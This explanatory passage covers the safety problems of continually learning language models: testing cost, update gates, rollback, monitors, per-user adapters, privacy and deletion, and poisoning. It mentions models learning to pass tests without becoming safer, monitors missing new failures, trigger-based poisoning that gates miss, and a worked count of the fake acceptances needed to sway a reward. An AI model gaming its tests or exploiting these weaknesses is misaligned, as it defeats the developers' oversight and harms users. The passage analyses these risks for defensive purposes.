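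Suppose a test suite has 10,000 questions and the answers average 500 tokens. One run generates five million tokens, so testing a shared model after each of 12 daily updates takes 60 million tokens a day. Testing a million private models once a day takes five trillion. If each model generates 20,000 tokens a day for its user, that adds up to 20 billion, so testing the models would generate 250 times as much text as serving the users.

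The developer could test a sample of the private models, but each one has learned from different conversations, and the sample could easily miss the few that went wrong. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues conclude in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testing every step is infeasible for a general-purpose system that adapts to each user. The paper covers all forms of continual learning, including memory, so keeping the weights fixed doesn't avoid the problem.

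Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. Barez and Chan both warn that if test conversations enter the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Even if a developer keeps those conversations out of the data, choosing updates by their test scores inflates those scores, as it does when choosing training recipes, so the final check needs separate tests.

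### Gates and rollback

An update gate releases a new version only if it passes certain tests, as Cursor's does. The choice of pass mark matters. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, an online guide, gives an invented example of accuracy before and after an update:

| | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 75% | 35% | 65% |
| After | 70% | 78% | 80% | 76% |

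A gate based only on the average score would accept this update, even though skill A fell by 15 points. Setting a minimum score for each skill would catch the loss, but nobody can list every skill a general chatbot has and every behavior it avoids.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose a gate compares each version with the previous one and allows the rate of correct refusals to fall by up to 0.1 percentage points. With 12 updates a day, the rate could fall by 12 points in ten days without failing a check. Comparing every version with the original model would prevent this, if the test were large enough to measure the change.

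Showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, again with no failures, and each kind of failure needs its own set of tests.

A developer also cannot test a model once and assume that the next update will be safe. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can give identical answers and then behave very differently after one more training step, though the researchers deliberately made their own test models fragile.

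If a developer releases a bad update, it can restore an earlier version. This is technically simple, but somebody first has to notice the problem, which took OpenAI about three days with GPT-4o. Rollback also discards anything useful the model has learned since the earlier version, and it can't undo decisions people have already made on bad advice. If the data that caused the problem stays in the training set, the next update may cause the same problem again.

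### Monitors and limits on change

Monitors check a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Chan lists them among the methods that might still work, because they don't depend on a test before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues are less optimistic, because developers calibrate monitors on the model as it was at release. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure. A filter for abusive language should keep working longer, because abuse looks much the same whichever model writes it.

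Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers agree when they should. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. A tester could ask a chatbot about refunds politely and then rudely, and compare the answers. This test needs no new answer key when the refund policy changes, but a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

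Another approach is to limit what training can change. Barez mentions keeping the model within a set distance of the version that passed its tests. But a small average distance can hide a serious change. If an update completely changes the answer to one prompt in 10,000, with a KL divergence of 5 on that prompt and 0 on the rest, the average divergence is only 0.0005. A limit strict enough to block this update would also block most useful learning.

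Barez also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. Chan has a similar idea, based on the philosopher Quine's picture of beliefs as a web in which experience changes the edges more readily than the centre. But nobody knows how to put a model's safe behaviour in one place. Freezing the main model isn't enough, since most of Domingues and colleagues' models became misaligned through LoRA adapters alone.

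If researchers could find the features inside a model that produce refusals, they could check after each update that those features still worked. Barez thinks this would take fewer resources than testing behaviour and might give earlier warning, but says the tools don't exist yet. This check would also miss an update that left the refusal features intact but caused harm in some other way.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose training a monitor to predict how a deployed model will change as it learns. To produce the training data, copies of a model would learn from simulated users, and testers would pause the learning at intervals to measure each copy's behaviour. The predictions might fail if tiny differences grow quickly. For example, a difference of 0.001 that doubles with each update reaches about 1 after ten updates. Learning may also settle into any of several patterns, and even if every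 copy in a trial turns out well, a rare path could still lead to a bad pattern.

The proposal has not yet been carried out, and the researchers say experiments are needed to show how common these obstacles are. In the meantime, they recommend using update methods that shrink small differences and pausing a model's learning before its behaviour becomes too hard to predict.

### What policies require after an update

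Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months, rather than with each release. It also commits the company to an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Changing a model's weights does not by itself trigger a report or an extra analysis.

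A company that updated a model every five hours would produce about 430 versions in three months. Comparing them with models already analysed makes sense, because many small gains in capability would eventually trigger a new analysis. But an update that made the model less honest without making it more capable would not trigger one.

Reporting more often might make the reports worse. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says it did this to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

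Under the European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose models, a developer must submit a safety report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If a model receives frequent small updates, someone has to decide when the risk has changed enough to require a new version of the report.

Medical regulators have dealt with a narrower version of this problem. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites principles that American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2023 on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use machine learning. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes changes in advance and how it will check them. This is feasible for software that reads one kind of scan, but the maker of a general chatbot can't describe in advance what millions of users will teach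 it.

### Serving a separate model to each user

A private copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million copies would need 140 petabytes. LoRA reduces this by leaving each large matrix W unchanged and training two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the input to that part of the model and y is the output. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% of W. If the same share applied to the whole 70-billion-weight model, each user's adapter would take up about 1.1 gigabytes.

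Private copies would also slow the service down. To generate a token, the chips must read nearly all of the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic for one request. Providers therefore process requests in batches, so that the chips read the weights once to produce a token for every user in the batch.

Suppose a group of chips can read 14 terabytes per second and serves 64 users at a time. Counting only the time needed to read weights, the speeds would be:

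| Setup | Data read for one token each | Time | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 140 GB | 10 ms | 6,400 |
| Shared model with 64 adapters | 210 GB | 15 ms | about 4,300 |
| 64 private copies | 8,960 GB | 640 ms | 100 |

Batching doesn't help when each user has a private copy of the model, because the chips have to read a different 140 gigabytes for each user. With adapters, the chips can still calculate Wx for the whole batch together, and only the small B(Ax) part differs between users. So the first products with personal weights will probably use adapters.

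An adapter works properly only with the model it was trained on. If the provider updates the shared model every few hours, a user's adapter may gradually stop working well, and retraining it requires the user's old data. A provider could avoid this by changing the shared model less often.

### Turning a document into an adapter

Training an adapter for each user or document takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The trained hypernetwork takes in a document and outputs a LoRA adapter in less than a second. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having the text in its input.

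The hypernetwork learns by minimising this divergence over many documents and questions:

KL( P(y | x, c; W) ‖ P(y | x; W + H(c)) )

Here c is the document, x is a question about it, y is an answer and H(c) is the adapter. The first distribution comes from the model with the document in its input, and the second from the model with the adapter and no document. This resembles the training in SDFT, except that the hypernetwork learns once how to turn a document into an adapter, and then does so for new documents with no further training.

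On a standard reading test, the model with the adapters achieved 82.5% of the score it got when it had the text. Answering a question about a 128,000-token document took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the document in the model's input, but less than 50 megabytes with an adapter.

*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, November 2026) tested whether Doc-to-LoRA could replace text notes about users. Derehag works for MidBrain, whose memory system puts such notes in the model's input. He found two main failures in the published version.

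First, the model mixed up facts from the same document. For example, if asked when a bridge opened, it might give the year its architect was born. Derehag looked at questions that the model answered correctly with the text but wrongly with the adapter. For 46% of these, the wrong answer was the correct answer to another question about the same passage. The adapter had stored much of the content without reliably linking each fact to the right question.

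The second failure was interference between documents. Derehag scored answers by how well their words matched the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect score. With one relevant document and seven irrelevant ones, the results were:

| How the model got the documents | Score |
|---|---|
| All eight as text | 0.870 |
| Adapter for the relevant document only | 0.740 |
| All eight adapters, scaled down | 0.301 |
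| All eight adapters, added together | 0.198 |

When the documents are text, the model's attention can mostly ignore the irrelevant ones, but an adapter changes the calculation for every question, even unrelated ones. Scaling down all the adapters helped only a little because it also weakened the relevant one. Derehag trained extra components to pick out the relevant document, but none did so reliably.

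The method did better on a four-choice test of users' preferences. Accuracy was 39.1% when one adapter held all the long-term notes about a user, and 39.0% when the notes were text. With a separate adapter for each note, accuracy fell to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The single adapter saved only 14% of the memory tokens, because other records stayed in the input as text. On one chip, the adapters made a Gemma model 17% slower with one user and 9% faster with 16 users.

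Derehag sees little reason to replace text notes with this method, and his results support that for the products he studied. But he tested only two small models and one kind of hypernetwork. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights. Given an adapter for an unseen document, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. *Internalizer* describes this as a basis for further work. Predicting a document's text is easier than using its facts, so the result doesn't show that the larger model avoids the failures Derehag found.

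### Personal data in the weights

A model can memorise parts of its training data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from the web pages it had trained on. A shared model that trains on private conversations could likewise repeat one user's secret to another. A database can check a user's permissions before it returns a record, but a model's weights have no such check for individual facts.

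Giving each user a private adapter prevents leaks between users, but an adapter shared by a whole company would not protect colleagues from each other. If it learned from the personnel department's conversations, it might reveal salaries to anyone who asked.

European data protection law gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have a company erase their data. A company can delete a stored note, and it can delete a private adapter or retrain it without that data. According to *vSFT* (2026), if a hypernetwork makes the adapters, the company can also store and edit them as text and rebuild them when needed. To remove a fact, it could delete the sentence that states it and make a new adapter.

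Deleting data from a shared model is much harder. The surest way is to go back to a version from before the data arrived and repeat all the later training without it. After six months of 12 updates a day, that means repeating about 2,200 updates. The stored user reactions would also be off-policy, because users were reacting to versions of the model that had learned from the deleted data.

Researchers have looked for shortcuts, known as unlearning, that train a model to stop producing certain information. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models regained the removed knowledge after fine-tuning on related data. This is a particular problem for a model that never stops training. Rollback also conflicts with deletion, because the old versions a developer keeps for safety still contain the data it promised to delete.

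Differential privacy is a more reliable protection. The developer limits how much each person's data can affect training and adds random noise, so that the final model would be nearly the same without any one person's data. This suits a model that learns general habits from millions of people, but not a shared model that is supposed to learn from one user's explanation.

### Users who try to corrupt the model

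In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts only repeated users' words on request, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. But the episode showed how quickly people will try to misuse a public system that learns from them.

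More recent research concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A few examples can sometimes be enough to cause bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. A gate would miss this behaviour unless its tests happened to include the cue. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that an attacker could also steer a learning system through a series of requests that each look harmless, so filtering them one at a time is hard.

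Having many genuine users offers some protection against fake feedback, but less for rare subjects. Suppose a reward has a 25% acceptance threshold, like Cursor Tab's, and real users accept a poor suggestion 20% of the time. Fake acceptances would have to make up just over 6% of all reactions to push the rate above 25%. That takes about 67,000 fake acceptances for a suggestion with a million genuine reactions, but only 67 for one with 1,000.

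Developers can limit the influence of each account, look for coordinated behaviour and hold new data back for review, but all of these measures slow down learning. If each user has a private adapter, an attacker can affect only their own version of the model, unless the assistant also learns from emails or web pages, which other people can write.

### What more money would solve

Much of this is ordinary engineering. Companies can already store adapters, serve them in batches, keep old versions and record what each update was trained on. If computing became 250 times cheaper, testing a million private models every day would cost as much as serving the users does now, but the tests would still cover only the behaviour someone had thought to check.

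The remaining problems need new methods:

| Task | What money and engineering can provide | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated tests after every update | Predicting changes that no test covers |
| Rollback | Stored versions and training records | Removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest |
| Personal weights | Fast serving of many adapters | Combining adapters without interference |
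| Privacy | Private adapters and editable notes | Reliable deletion from shared weights |
| Security | Account limits and review of new data | Telling an honest correction from an attack |

Protecting users' privacy and resisting attackers are especially difficult for a shared model that learns from individual users, because both require that no single person can change the model much. To learn a new refund policy from one employee, the model has to change a lot in response to one person. A developer can avoid this conflict by keeping what each user teaches in notes or a private adapter, and updating the shared weights only with lessons that many people's data support. The drawback is that one user's discovery won't reach the others until enough of them have made it too, or until somebody at the company has checked it.
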